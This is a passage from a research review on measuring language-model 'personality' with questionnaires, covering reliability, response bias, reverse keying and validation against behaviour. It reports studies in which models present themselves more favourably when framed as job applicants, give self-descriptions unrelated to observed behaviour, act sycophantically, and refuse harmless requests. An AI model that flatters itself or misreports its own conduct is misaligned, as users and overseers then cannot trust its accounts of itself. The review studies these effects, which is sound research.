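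Even among Hung's instruments, those with similar formats agreed. Averaged over all eight models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated .99 and the two points tasks .86, while forced choice correlated .01 and −.29 with the points tasks. Hung wrote part of the verbal task himself and can't fully rule out an error of direction behind the negative figure. Two personality questionnaires with the same kind of answer scale might therefore agree well, but this would be little evidence that a different format would give the same result. The figure of 38 is also only a rough guide, because the projection treats instruments as independent draws from one pool, and 38 instruments closely resembling the forced choice would not have the predicted effect.

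Reliability also varied widely among the 15 averaged outcomes. Analysed separately, willingness to accept human oversight had a coefficient of .894 with five instruments and five repetitions, and criticism had .769. Deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations all had coefficients of zero. The study couldn't distinguish stable differences between the five models from noise on these four outcomes, but such differences may still exist. The separate analyses are closer to the usual case of one trait score per model, and they suggest that reliability has to be established for each trait.

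Hung, an independent researcher, did the study during a short research sprint, using one access service, one language and one day of data collection. The dropped models may well differ from the rest, since refusals and malformed answers caused many of the gaps in the data. The most serious limit is the number of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalisability theory to five or six models, using four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and manages its task. Depending on which data the analysis included, the coefficient was .00, .37 or .58, with intervals from zero to .75, .89 and .87 respectively. With so few models, the same measurements could be worthless or nearly good enough for decisions about individual models. Adding repetitions or items would hardly narrow those intervals, because the variance between models would still be estimated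 from only five or six of them.

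## Can answers be consistent without a trait behind them?

Suppose one model answers 4 to every statement on a five-point scale, a second answers 3 and a third answers 2. Each model is perfectly consistent, but none of the answers depends on what the statements say. If all the items are forward-keyed, the first model scores highest on every item and the third lowest, so the items correlate perfectly and alpha is 1. Psychologists use the term "response bias" for a tendency to choose one end of the answer scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Like any consistent tendency, it is part of the "true score", so alpha counts it as reliable variance. To distinguish it from a trait, a researcher needs items on which the bias and the trait would lead to opposite answers.

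### Trait and bias in one equation

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write each answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's position on the answer scale, and the bias is the number of points by which the respondent's answers shift up or down on every item. For example, a five-point neuroticism questionnaire might have the forward-keyed item "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool". Without noise, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers 4 and 2, while a respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 and 4. After the researcher flips the second answer and averages the two, the first respondent scores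 4 and the second scores 3. With only "I worry about things", both would have scored 4.

Forward and reverse items together also give separate estimates of the trait and the bias. Half the difference between the forward and reverse answers estimates how far the trait lies from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. The model that answered 6 and 3 to the TIPI's extraversion items has an estimated trait of 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and an estimated bias of 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. If its bias were one point higher, it would answer 7 and 4, and its extraversion score would still be 5.5.

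With many items, the noise in each respondent's averages becomes small. The forward average is then close to trait + bias, and the reverse average, before flipping, is close to 2 × midpoint − trait + bias. The bias has a plus sign in both, while the trait has a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other. Across respondents, this gives

covariance of the two averages = variance of bias − variance of trait

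If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on forward-keyed items have low averages on reverse-keyed items, so the two averages correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, those who choose high numbers on one set of items also choose them on the other, so the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are unrelated and the noise is negligible, the share of variance due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation. Bias then accounts for none of the variance at r = −1, half at r = 0 and all of it at r = +1.

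### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to the IPIP-NEO-300, the same 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues used. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each Big Five trait are reverse-keyed. They tested 56 instruction-trained models, of which 46 were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary, including Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature zero, and compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people. The table shows the correlations between average scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

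| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people. The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowers the correlations but changes none of the signs. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the results either, since no correlation moved by more than .08 when Meyer and colleagues removed the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation.

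Even a modest bias could account for 81% to 90% of the variance between chatbots, because in their default manner they may differ very little in the traits themselves. In the ten proprietary models, at least, the bias was milder than that share might suggest. It was about the same as the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, roughly double on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. These models' forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open models. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive. Larger open models had only slightly less bias than smaller ones. The correlations between model size and bias ranged from −.14 to −.25, and none were significant.

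Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average person, and on that comparison even the proprietary models are consistently more biased. The researchers prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual people's answers. But averaging also removes much of the bias, since some people are biased upward and others downward, so the comparison makes people look less biased than they are.

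A second test used 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them questionnaires and some of them choices between gambles. Two items with the same keying have a covariance of trait variance + bias variance. Two items with opposite keying, after flipping, have a covariance of trait variance − bias variance. In a long scale where a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance is therefore about

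trait variance + (1 − 2p)² × bias variance

The bias counts in full when p = 0 and drops out when p = .5. Balancing the keying should therefore reduce the agreement between items only slightly if a trait produces it, and eliminate it if bias does.

The models' consistency did disappear on balanced instruments. The mean correlation between items was .61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, with alpha between .85 and .96, but it was about zero on balanced instruments, where alpha went as low as −.52. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the mean correlation between items, compared with −.41 for people. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions, such as keeping earlier items in the conversation or reversing the answer scale, and the correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95. The instruments differ in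 more than their keying, so this correlation alone can't prove that keying is the cause. But models also scored differently on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves of the same instrument, as expected if bias is responsible.

One objection to this interpretation is that a model might rate both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" as inaccurate because it denies having feelings at all. The equation would then record a downward bias even though the model was responding to the content of the statements. This could explain some of the bias on the personality items, since many of them assume a body or a social life. It doesn't explain bias on the gambles, where a choice is forward-keyed if the risky option is labeled B and reverse-keyed if it is labeled A. A model that prefers the letter B looks risk-seeking on the forward-keyed choices and cautious on the reverse-keyed ones.

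### Not simply a tendency to agree

Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean toward higher answers and others toward lower ones. Acquiescence, the best-known response bias in people, is a tendency to agree with any statement. It doesn't fit this pattern, because models that had learned it, perhaps from training to please users, should all lean the same way. A model's bias was stable within one questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and gambles. Meyer and colleagues offer no firm explanation for where the bias comes from.

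Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for acquiescence by putting questions about legal texts to five models in several wordings. When GPT-4o chose between two named answers to the English questions, it picked the first 2,129 times out of 3,394. A consistent model would then have said "yes" 2,129 times when asked whether the first answer was right, and "no" 2,129 times when asked whether it disagreed with the first answer. GPT-4o said "yes" only 1,249 times and "no" only 1,476 times. By this comparison, all five models became more likely to reject whatever answer the question offered, whether that took a "no" or a "yes". Braun instead concludes that models favour the word "no", because GPT-4o's 1,476 "no" answers exceed the 1,265 times it had picked the second answer. But a "no" to the disagreement question means the first answer, which GPT-4o had picked 2,129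 times. Both interpretations rule out a general tendency to agree, at least for these models and texts. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

To correct for bias, a researcher therefore has to estimate its amount and direction from each model's own answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Subtracting a standard amount from every model's score won't work.

### How much is left when the bias is removed?

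Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent in its default state, and they note that assigned characters could give different results. The findings of Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that they do. On the same nearly balanced questionnaire, instruction-trained PaLM models playing many characters had alphas in the mid to high .90s. Because 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed, a uniform lean towards one end of the scale could hardly produce such values, so the characters must have differed in how they responded to the content of the items. The two studies are compatible because the first compares models and the second compares characters.

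*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* seems harder to reconcile with the bias account, but its high alphas don't rule bias out. It tested 25 models in their default state, and its five scales had alphas of at least .93 even though about half of the statements in its item pool were reverse-keyed. The method may explain much of this consistency. Each item score is the average of 30 runs, which removes most of the sampling noise. The study also kept only the 100 of 240 items that loaded clearly on one factor, and it aligned each item by the sign of its loading, not by its intended keying. If a response bias produced a factor, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would load on it with the same sign, so this alignment would leave the bias in the score.

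Better evidence for real differences between models comes from a task that doesn't ask about traits. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how arousing, concrete or moral a word is, with five repetitions per word. They divided the variation in ratings into four parts: what the models agree on about a word, a model's general lean towards high or low numbers, a model's particular reaction to a particular word, and noise. On average, agreement accounted for 32.1% of the variance and particular reactions for 16.9%, which leaves about half for general lean and noise together. The 16.9% can't come from a lean that affects all words alike. The particular reactions were also related across dimensions, since a model's deviations on one dimension were easier to predict from its own deviations on the others than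 from those of other models.

Models therefore have stable peculiarities beyond response bias. But Kriegmair and Wulff needed over five million ratings per dimension to measure them. The share ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. They leave open whether these reactions predict anything else a model does. A stable reaction to individual words is also much narrower than a trait, which should show up across many statements.

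Persona prompts can make answers too consistent in another way. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found alphas above the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, by .05 at the median. The paper attributes this to the models using less of the answer scale than people do. That explanation is incomplete, because less variation raises alpha only if the noise shrinks more than the differences that items share. The paper also reports that subscales that are distinct in people's answers merged into one in the models' answers, as if each character had a single overall direction that decided every answer. This would both raise alpha on each subscale and make the subscales correlate.

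Song and Hong (2026) show in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* that a high alpha can reveal little about such answers. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, answer 14 questions about digital skills as 1,300 Korean characters, whose age, education, region and sex matched the population. Alpha was about .94, but the characters chose the lowest category ("not at all") in only 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, compared with 13.7% to 21.5% for the 6,245 adults in a national survey. Among people aged 60 or over with at most primary education, 86.3% said they could do none of the computer tasks, but none of the matching characters did. Neither reversing the order of the categories nor adding information about each character produced the missing low answers. All 14 questions ask what a person can do, so the researchers had no reverse-keyed items with which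 to check for a tendency to choose high numbers.

### Why alpha prefers the worse of two short scales

Response bias is especially harmful in a two-item scale, because researchers are likely to choose the items by alpha. Suppose the variance across models is .15 for the trait and .85 for bias, and the noise in each answer has a variance of 1. The ratio of trait to bias is about what Meyer and colleagues found, but the amount of noise is an assumption.

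With two forward-keyed items, each answer has a variance of 2, and the two answers have a covariance of .15 + .85 = 1. They therefore correlate .50, and alpha is .67. Averaging the two answers halves the noise variance to .50, so the score has a variance of .15 + .85 + .50 = 1.50. The trait contributes .15 of this, or 10%.

With one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item, the covariance after flipping is .15 − .85 = −.70. The correlation is −.35, and alpha is 2 × (−.35) / (1 − .35) = −1.08. But the bias now has opposite signs in the two answers, so it cancels in the average. The variance of the score is .15 + .50 = .65, and the trait contributes 23% of it. The table also shows this calculation for people, with the variances of trait and bias swapped.

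| Respondents | Items | Alpha | Trait | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two forward | .67 | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| Models | One forward, one reverse | −1.08 | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| People | Two forward | .67 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| People | One forward, one reverse | .52 | 63% | 0% | 37% |

For the two forward-keyed items, alpha is .67 in both groups, although the trait accounts for 57% of the score's variance in people and only 10% in models. The balanced scale has a lower alpha in both groups even though it measures the trait better, if only slightly better in people. With models, a researcher who saw the balanced scale's alpha of −1.08 would probably drop the reverse-keyed item as faulty and write a second forward-keyed one. That would raise alpha to a respectable .67 but cut the trait's share of the variance by more than half.

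Adding items helps only if the keying is balanced. Ten forward-keyed items would have an alpha of .91, but the trait would account for only 14% of the score variance, and adding more such items could never raise this above 15%. Five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items would have an alpha of just .22, but the trait would account for 60% of the variance. A scale with an odd number of items can't be exactly balanced. With two forward-keyed items and one reverse-keyed item, a ninth of the bias variance remains in the score. With a single item, all of it remains, and the bias can't be detected from the answer.

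The TIPI measures each trait with one positively keyed item and one reverse-keyed item, which protects its scores from a uniform lean toward agreeing or disagreeing. A scale made up only of statements such as "I am honest" and "I tell the truth" lacks this protection. If researchers measure two traits with such scales, the same lean affects both scores and can make them correlate even when the traits are unrelated.

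Balanced keying also has limits. A model that answers 7 to everything scores exactly 4 on every TIPI trait, which looks like a moderate personality but contains no information. Researchers should therefore report the forward and reverse averages as well as the combined score. The bias also cancels only if it shifts both answers by the same amount, and an answer already at the end of the scale can't shift any further in that direction. In people, reverse-keyed items may also measure a trait slightly less well than forward-keyed ones, which could explain part of the −.41 in the human data.

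Meyer and colleagues suggest a simpler variant for items that are hard to reverse: keep the statements as they are but flip the answer scale for half of them, so that a high number means agreement on some items and disagreement on others. Nobody has tested whether this works. Flipping the scale for all items did not help, because the answers were still skewed in the same direction on every item.

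### Social desirability passes the keying test

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A respondent who wants to seem calm disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", and so does a respondent who really is calm. In the equation, desirability is multiplied by the keying just as the trait is, so flipping the reverse-keyed answer doesn't separate desirability from the trait. Part of the trait variance that Meyer and colleagues found may therefore be desirability, and so may some of the .15 in the two-item example.

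If all models describe themselves too favorably by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but comparisons with human norms are wrong. If the amount varies between models, the resulting differences in scores look like differences in the trait.

Longer questionnaires don't solve this. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, measured the dark triad in seven models with about 1,000 short scenarios per trait. When the prompt described the questionnaire as part of a job application at a psychological treatment centre, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism fell, although the prompt didn't tell them to make a good impression. When the prompt told the models to present themselves as ruthless, most models' scores on these two traits rose by more than 70 percentage points, which mainly shows that they followed the instruction. The drop in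 the job application condition is more relevant to short scales, because it appeared in scores averaged over about 1,000 scenarios, and adding items doesn't shrink a systematic shift of this kind.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Psychologists have a different remedy for desirability, the forced-choice questionnaire, in which the respondent reads two statements and picks the better description. If both are equally flattering, the respondent can't choose the more flattering one. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a questionnaire for language models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 100 personality statements for desirability on a nine-point scale. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated .95 with people's. A computer search then selected 30 pairs in which the two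 statements measured different Big Five traits and were as close as possible in desirability, with a largest gap of 0.18 points. One pair matches "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00, and another matches "Worry about things" (2.70) with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63).

If every choice between two statements simply gave a point to one trait, the total over the five traits would be the same for every respondent, and a high score on one trait would force lower scores on others. Five scores with equal variances and a fixed total correlate −.25 on average, whatever the respondents are like, so they couldn't be used to tell whether the traits themselves are linked. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which a statement's appeal to a respondent depends on the respondent's level of the trait it measures. The answer depends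 on the difference in appeal between the two statements, and the model uses many answers to estimate a separate level for each trait.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented characters, each with an assigned level on all five traits. They rated the 60 statements one by one on a seven-point scale and compared the 30 pairs on a seven-point scale from "left much more" to "right much more". They did both twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Okada and colleagues measured faking as the average shift between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the shift across characters.

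With single ratings, the instruction to impress moved scores in the flattering direction for every model on every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant, compared with only 4 of 45 with matched pairs. Averaged over the five traits, the effect size was above 0.5 for most models with ratings and typically below that with pairs. This effect size is calculated by dividing by the spread of the shifts rather than the spread of the trait, so a small shift that is nearly the same for all 50 characters counts as a large effect.

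A format could also stop faking by making all answers meaningless, so Okada and colleagues checked whether the scores still matched the assigned profiles. Under the honest instruction, the correlation between assigned and estimated levels was at least .50 with pairs for most models, though ratings often gave higher correlations. At .50, the score captures only a quarter of the variance in the assigned levels. Pairs therefore protect against faking but often measure the profiles less accurately, partly because the design used 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons, which contain less information.

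The experiment tests resistance to an explicit request to impress, in models that play a described character. It provides less evidence about models in their default state, which may present themselves favourably without being asked and have no assigned profile to check the scores against. The questionnaire also isn't very short, with 12 of its 60 statements devoted to each trait. A version with two statements per trait would have only five pairs, and Okada and colleagues did not test one. Their statistical model would have to estimate each trait from two comparisons, each of which also depends on another trait. Response bias could also return, because a model that prefers high numbers favours the statement on the right. Okada and colleagues assigned the sides at random, which works reasonably well over 30 pairs, but with five a researcher would have to balance them by hand.

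## Do short questionnaires agree with longer ones and with behaviour?

Balanced keying and matched pairs remove some known biases from a short questionnaire, but a researcher still needs outside evidence that its scores measure the traits they are named after. That evidence can come from a longer questionnaire on the same traits or from the model's behaviour when it isn't being asked to describe itself. A short scale can agree with the longer one without predicting behaviour. For example, two extraversion items might reproduce a ten-item score almost perfectly even if neither score is related to how sociable the model's replies are.

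### Short forms against long forms

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, made both comparisons on eight open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. For personality, they used the 44-item BFI and the BFI-10, which has two items per trait. For values, they used the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which measure the same ten values, such as security, power and benevolence. Each PVQ item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person.

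They ranked the five traits or ten values within each model, once from the short form and once from the long form, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was .77 for the personality forms and .74 for the value forms. On the personality forms, seven of the eight models had correlations between .67 and 1.00, but the largest model, Qwen3-235B, had a correlation of only .21. A ranking of five traits is a coarse measure, though. Swapping two neighbouring traits lowers the correlation from 1 to .9, and correlations between unrelated rankings of five traits have a standard deviation of .5. The .21 could come from a few traits with close scores changing places.

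These averages don't measure whether the short form puts different models in the right order. Suppose the long form gives model A 3.6 for extraversion and 2.2 for neuroticism, and gives model B 3.4 and 2.0. The short form gives A 3.4 and 2.0, and gives B 3.6 and 2.2. Both forms rank extraversion above neuroticism in each model, so they agree perfectly by this measure, but the long form scores A higher on both traits and the short form scores B higher. A claim that two traits are correlated across models depends on the order of the models.

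The difference matters in real data. Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave five questionnaires, including the BFI and the TIPI, to GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and three small Llama models. They first had GPT-4o reword the items, because the models might have seen the originals in training. The average scores they published yield the following rank correlations between the BFI and the TIPI:

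| What the two forms rank | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Five traits, with both forms answered by the same model | .87 |
| Five traits, with the BFI answered by one model and the TIPI by another | .85 |
| Five models, on one trait at a time | .20 |

Nearly all of the TIPI's apparent agreement in the first row reflects a profile that the five models share, with high openness and conscientiousness and low neuroticism. The agreement is almost as high when the two sets of scores come from different models. When models are compared with each other on each trait, the average drops to .20, ranging from .97 for extraversion to −.67 for neuroticism.

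The data cover only five models, with scores rounded to one decimal place, so they can't show how well the TIPI orders models in general. There may also have been an error in rewording or scoring the BFI neuroticism items, because all five models score at or above the midpoint of the scale, while every model scores below it on the other three Big Five questionnaires. Leaving neuroticism out raises the average to .41. Even so, a figure like .77 for traits within a model isn't evidence that a short form can compare models.

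Shared content probably raises the .77 as well, since the BFI-10 shares its items with the BFI and the PVQ-21 is a shortened PVQ-40. Song and colleagues also set the temperature to zero and used nearly identical prompts for the two BFI forms, with the same words before each item and the same five answer labels. A model will usually give the same answer to two nearly identical prompts, and any response bias affects both forms. A fairer test would compare the BFI-10 with the 34 BFI items it leaves out.

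Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, compared more questionnaire lengths, but in a different task. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 real people and had the models answer personality questionnaires as those people. These ranged from 300 items down to the 15-item BFI-2-XS, which has three items per trait, and the ten-item TIPI. The researchers then measured how far the resulting trait scores were from the people's own scores. Error tended to be larger and more variable with the shortest questionnaires, though not for every model, trait and type of prompt.

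This is expected if averaging fewer answers leaves more noise. But a small error in this task doesn't mean that a questionnaire has captured the person's traits. On the 60-item form, Gemma's average error for openness was 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them. Drawing scores at random from a large population's distribution gave an error of 0.68. Most people in the sample were fairly open, so a model that describes everyone that way will get a small average error with a questionnaire of almost any length.

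### Self-description and the replies a model favours

To measure behaviour without relying on self-description, Song and colleagues used an existing dataset of 104 real questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, each with five possible replies. A total of 681 people had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking and had also completed the BFI-10 and the PVQ-21. A reply counts as agreeable if these closeness ratings correlated with people's agreeableness scores at .30 or higher.

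The researchers then calculated how probable each reply was as a model's answer to the question. A model's score for a trait is

trait score = average over questions of (average log-probability of the replies tagged with the trait)

A model gets a high agreeableness score if it assigns high probability to agreeable replies. The model never answers a question about itself, and the researchers don't have to judge free text.

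The trait rankings from this measure had an average correlation of .26 with the rankings from the BFI-44 and .11 with those from the BFI-10. For values, the average correlations were .31 with the long form and .28 with the short one. All four are far below the agreement between short and long forms.

The difference between .26 for the longer questionnaire and .11 for the shorter one comes mostly from Qwen3-235B, whose correlations were .90 with the BFI-44 and .05 with the BFI-10. Without this model, the averages are .17 and .12. In two of the other models, the BFI-10 agreed better with the reply probabilities than the BFI-44 did.

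The reply measure is also flawed because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the words, which gives longer replies lower scores. If each word piece has a log-probability of −1, a reply of 40 pieces scores −40 and one of 60 scores −60, whatever their content. A trait whose tagged replies are long will therefore rank low. Dividing by length changed some of the correlations, but the questionnaires still agreed significantly more with each other than with the replies.

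Some of the tags are probably wrong as well. With about 46 ratings per reply, a correlation of .30 or more arises by chance about 2% of the time. There are 2,600 combinations of reply and trait, so chance could account for up to a quarter of the 228 trait tags.

Still, even the BFI-10 predicts to some extent which replies a person will identify with. Song and colleagues worked out the links between traits and replies from four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, who felt closer to the replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. It was therefore reasonable to expect a similar link in models.

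### Items that reveal what they measure

The models' answers to the questionnaires were nevertheless consistent. On average, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in a model's BFI-44 item scores, compared with about 9% expected by chance. In the reply probabilities, the trait explained no more of the variance than expected by chance.

Song and colleagues suspected that the models recognised which trait each item measured. To test this, they gave seven of the models an item and a trait definition, and asked whether the item measured that trait. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. The mean F1 was .83 for the BFI-44 and .80 for the BFI-10, but only .09 for the replies. An item such as "has a forgiving nature" almost names agreeableness, while advice about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly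 cinema outing does not. A model that recognises the trait can answer all the items for that trait consistently and in a flattering way.

The researchers tested this explanation by rewriting the items to hide the trait. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variance explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24% on the BFI-44, with a drop in all eight models, and from 53% to 43% on the PVQ-40, with a drop in only five. Agreement with the reply measure rose on average for both questionnaires.

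These results fit the explanation, but the rewriting changed the items' content as well as the visibility of the trait. Someone who keeps talking after everyone else has stopped is more extreme and less pleasant than a talkative person, so a model could accept the old item and reject the new one for that reason. The models also still recognised the trait fairly well after the rewriting, with an F1 of .68 compared with .85 before. Recognition therefore probably contributes to the consistency, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

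The difference between questionnaire answers and reply probabilities was even clearer when models were assigned characters. Song and colleagues told the models to answer as, for example, an old person or a left-wing person, and compared the changes in ten values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when two sets of changes have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was .60 for the PVQ-40 and .47 for the PVQ-21, but −.03 for the reply probabilities. The characters did change the reply probabilities, but not in the pattern found in the survey. Researchers who use such characters in place of survey respondents could therefore get realistic questionnaire answers from a model whose other replies don't fit the character.

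### A hundred items and alphas above .93

Questionnaires may fail on models because they measure human traits, such as extraversion, that don't describe well how chatbots differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* was designed to test this, using items about habits that models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and giving more than the user asked for. The final 100 items form five scales, which are much longer and have much higher alphas than those of any short form.

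The 25 models wrote 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. In total, 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows how each model's average self-description correlated with these ratings.

| Scale | Items | Alpha | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 29 | .97 | .18 | .53 | .59 |
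| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | 26 | .97 | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | 16 | .94 | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 10 | .93 | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, unrequested offers) | 19 | .94 | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and LLM judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. People rated Claude Opus 4.6 slightly more guarded than average, though it described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded.

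Noise in the human ratings lowers these correlations, but it can't explain figures this low. According to the paper's estimates, the ratings were reliable enough to allow maximum correlations of .55 to .78, depending on the scale. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, yet its correlation with self-description was −.14. With 25 models, the estimates for single scales are imprecise, and the true correlation for any one of them could still be moderate. The mean correlation is more informative because its interval runs from −.07 to .18.

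Verbosity is the partial exception, though its interval includes zero (−.18 to .70). Models that described themselves as verbose did not clearly write more words (.12). Self-described verbosity was somewhat more strongly related to the number of unrequested offers of further help (.35).

A researcher couldn't have detected any of this from alpha, or from repeating the questionnaire, since scores from different sets of runs correlated at least .965. A different type of question might have revealed it. The study also included short scenarios with four possible actions, aimed at the same habits as the direct statements. The models' rankings on the scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on the statements, with a mean correlation of −.07. Adding more statements of the same type would have made the original scores more precise without resolving that disagreement.

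The paper's conclusion that self-description and behaviour are largely unrelated in current models may be too broad. The scoring leaves room for response bias, and if the scales contain it, the low correlations partly reflect a bias that better keying could remove. The 20 prompts, only four for each scale, are also a small sample of behaviour. Still, this questionnaire's length and high alphas did not make its scores valid.

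For responsiveness, self-description correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with people's (p = .04 for the difference). The correlation with the judges remained after accounting for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The difference is only suggestive, because it comes from one uncorrected test on 25 models. But a researcher who validates a short scale against another language model's ratings could be measuring an outlook that the two models share.

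### Personality scores and psychological tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used tasks from human psychology as their measure of behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-trained models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, and then tested them on four kinds of behaviour:

- risk-taking, measured by how many of 32 cards a model turns over when some cards win points and others lose them
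- social bias, measured by whether a model pairs names from one social group with good words and names from another with bad words
- honesty, measured by whether a model's confidence in its answers matches their accuracy and stays the same when it reviews them
- sycophancy, measured by whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees

Research on humans predicts the direction of many links between these behaviours and the traits. In the models, about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The proportion of links in the predicted direction was somewhat higher for larger models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

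These percentages are weak evidence about whether a language model that scores higher than other models on a trait also behaves differently from them. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so its trait scores could vary only across 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. The analysis also adjusted for prompt and temperature, which left mostly the differences between repetitions of the same measurement. Those differences are close to pure noise, and noise in one conversation can't predict noise in another.

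The experiment with assigned characters avoids this problem because it changed the trait scores a great deal. Telling models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores (a coefficient of 3.95) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = .67). Researchers who saw only the questionnaire results would have thought that the instruction had changed the model's character. However, agreeableness doesn't predict conformity very strongly in people either, so even a model that had become more agreeable might have shown only a small change on this task.

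### The case for a few narrow items

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a later paper by much of the same team, argued that the earlier tests had used the wrong kind of questionnaire. In people, broad traits rarely correlate more than about .20 with a specific behaviour, while the stated intention to do a particular thing correlates about .47 with doing it. The paper therefore compared the BFI-44 with short scales based on the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, an intention depends on a person's attitude to an action, the pressure they feel from others, and how much control they have over the action. Each scale had about three or four items that named the task, such as one about the intention to turn cards over carefully in the card game. The researchers tested 11 models on versions of the four tasks from the earlier study.

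When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the narrow scales did much better. For the three tasks where the theory predicts a positive link, the table shows the strongest scale of each kind and how the narrow scale did when the task was in a separate conversation.

| Task | BFI-44, same conversation | Narrow scale, same conversation | Narrow scale, separate conversations |
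|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | up to .07 | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | up to .07 | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | up to .07 | .22 | .12 |

The narrow scales achieved this with lower alphas. Across assigned characters, the three intention items had a mean alpha of .71, compared with .79 to .86 for the BFI scales. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the intention items correlated about .45 with each other and the eight extraversion items about .43, so the intention scale had a lower alpha because it had fewer items. A researcher who chose the questionnaire with the higher alphas would have picked the BFI, even though it predicted nothing.

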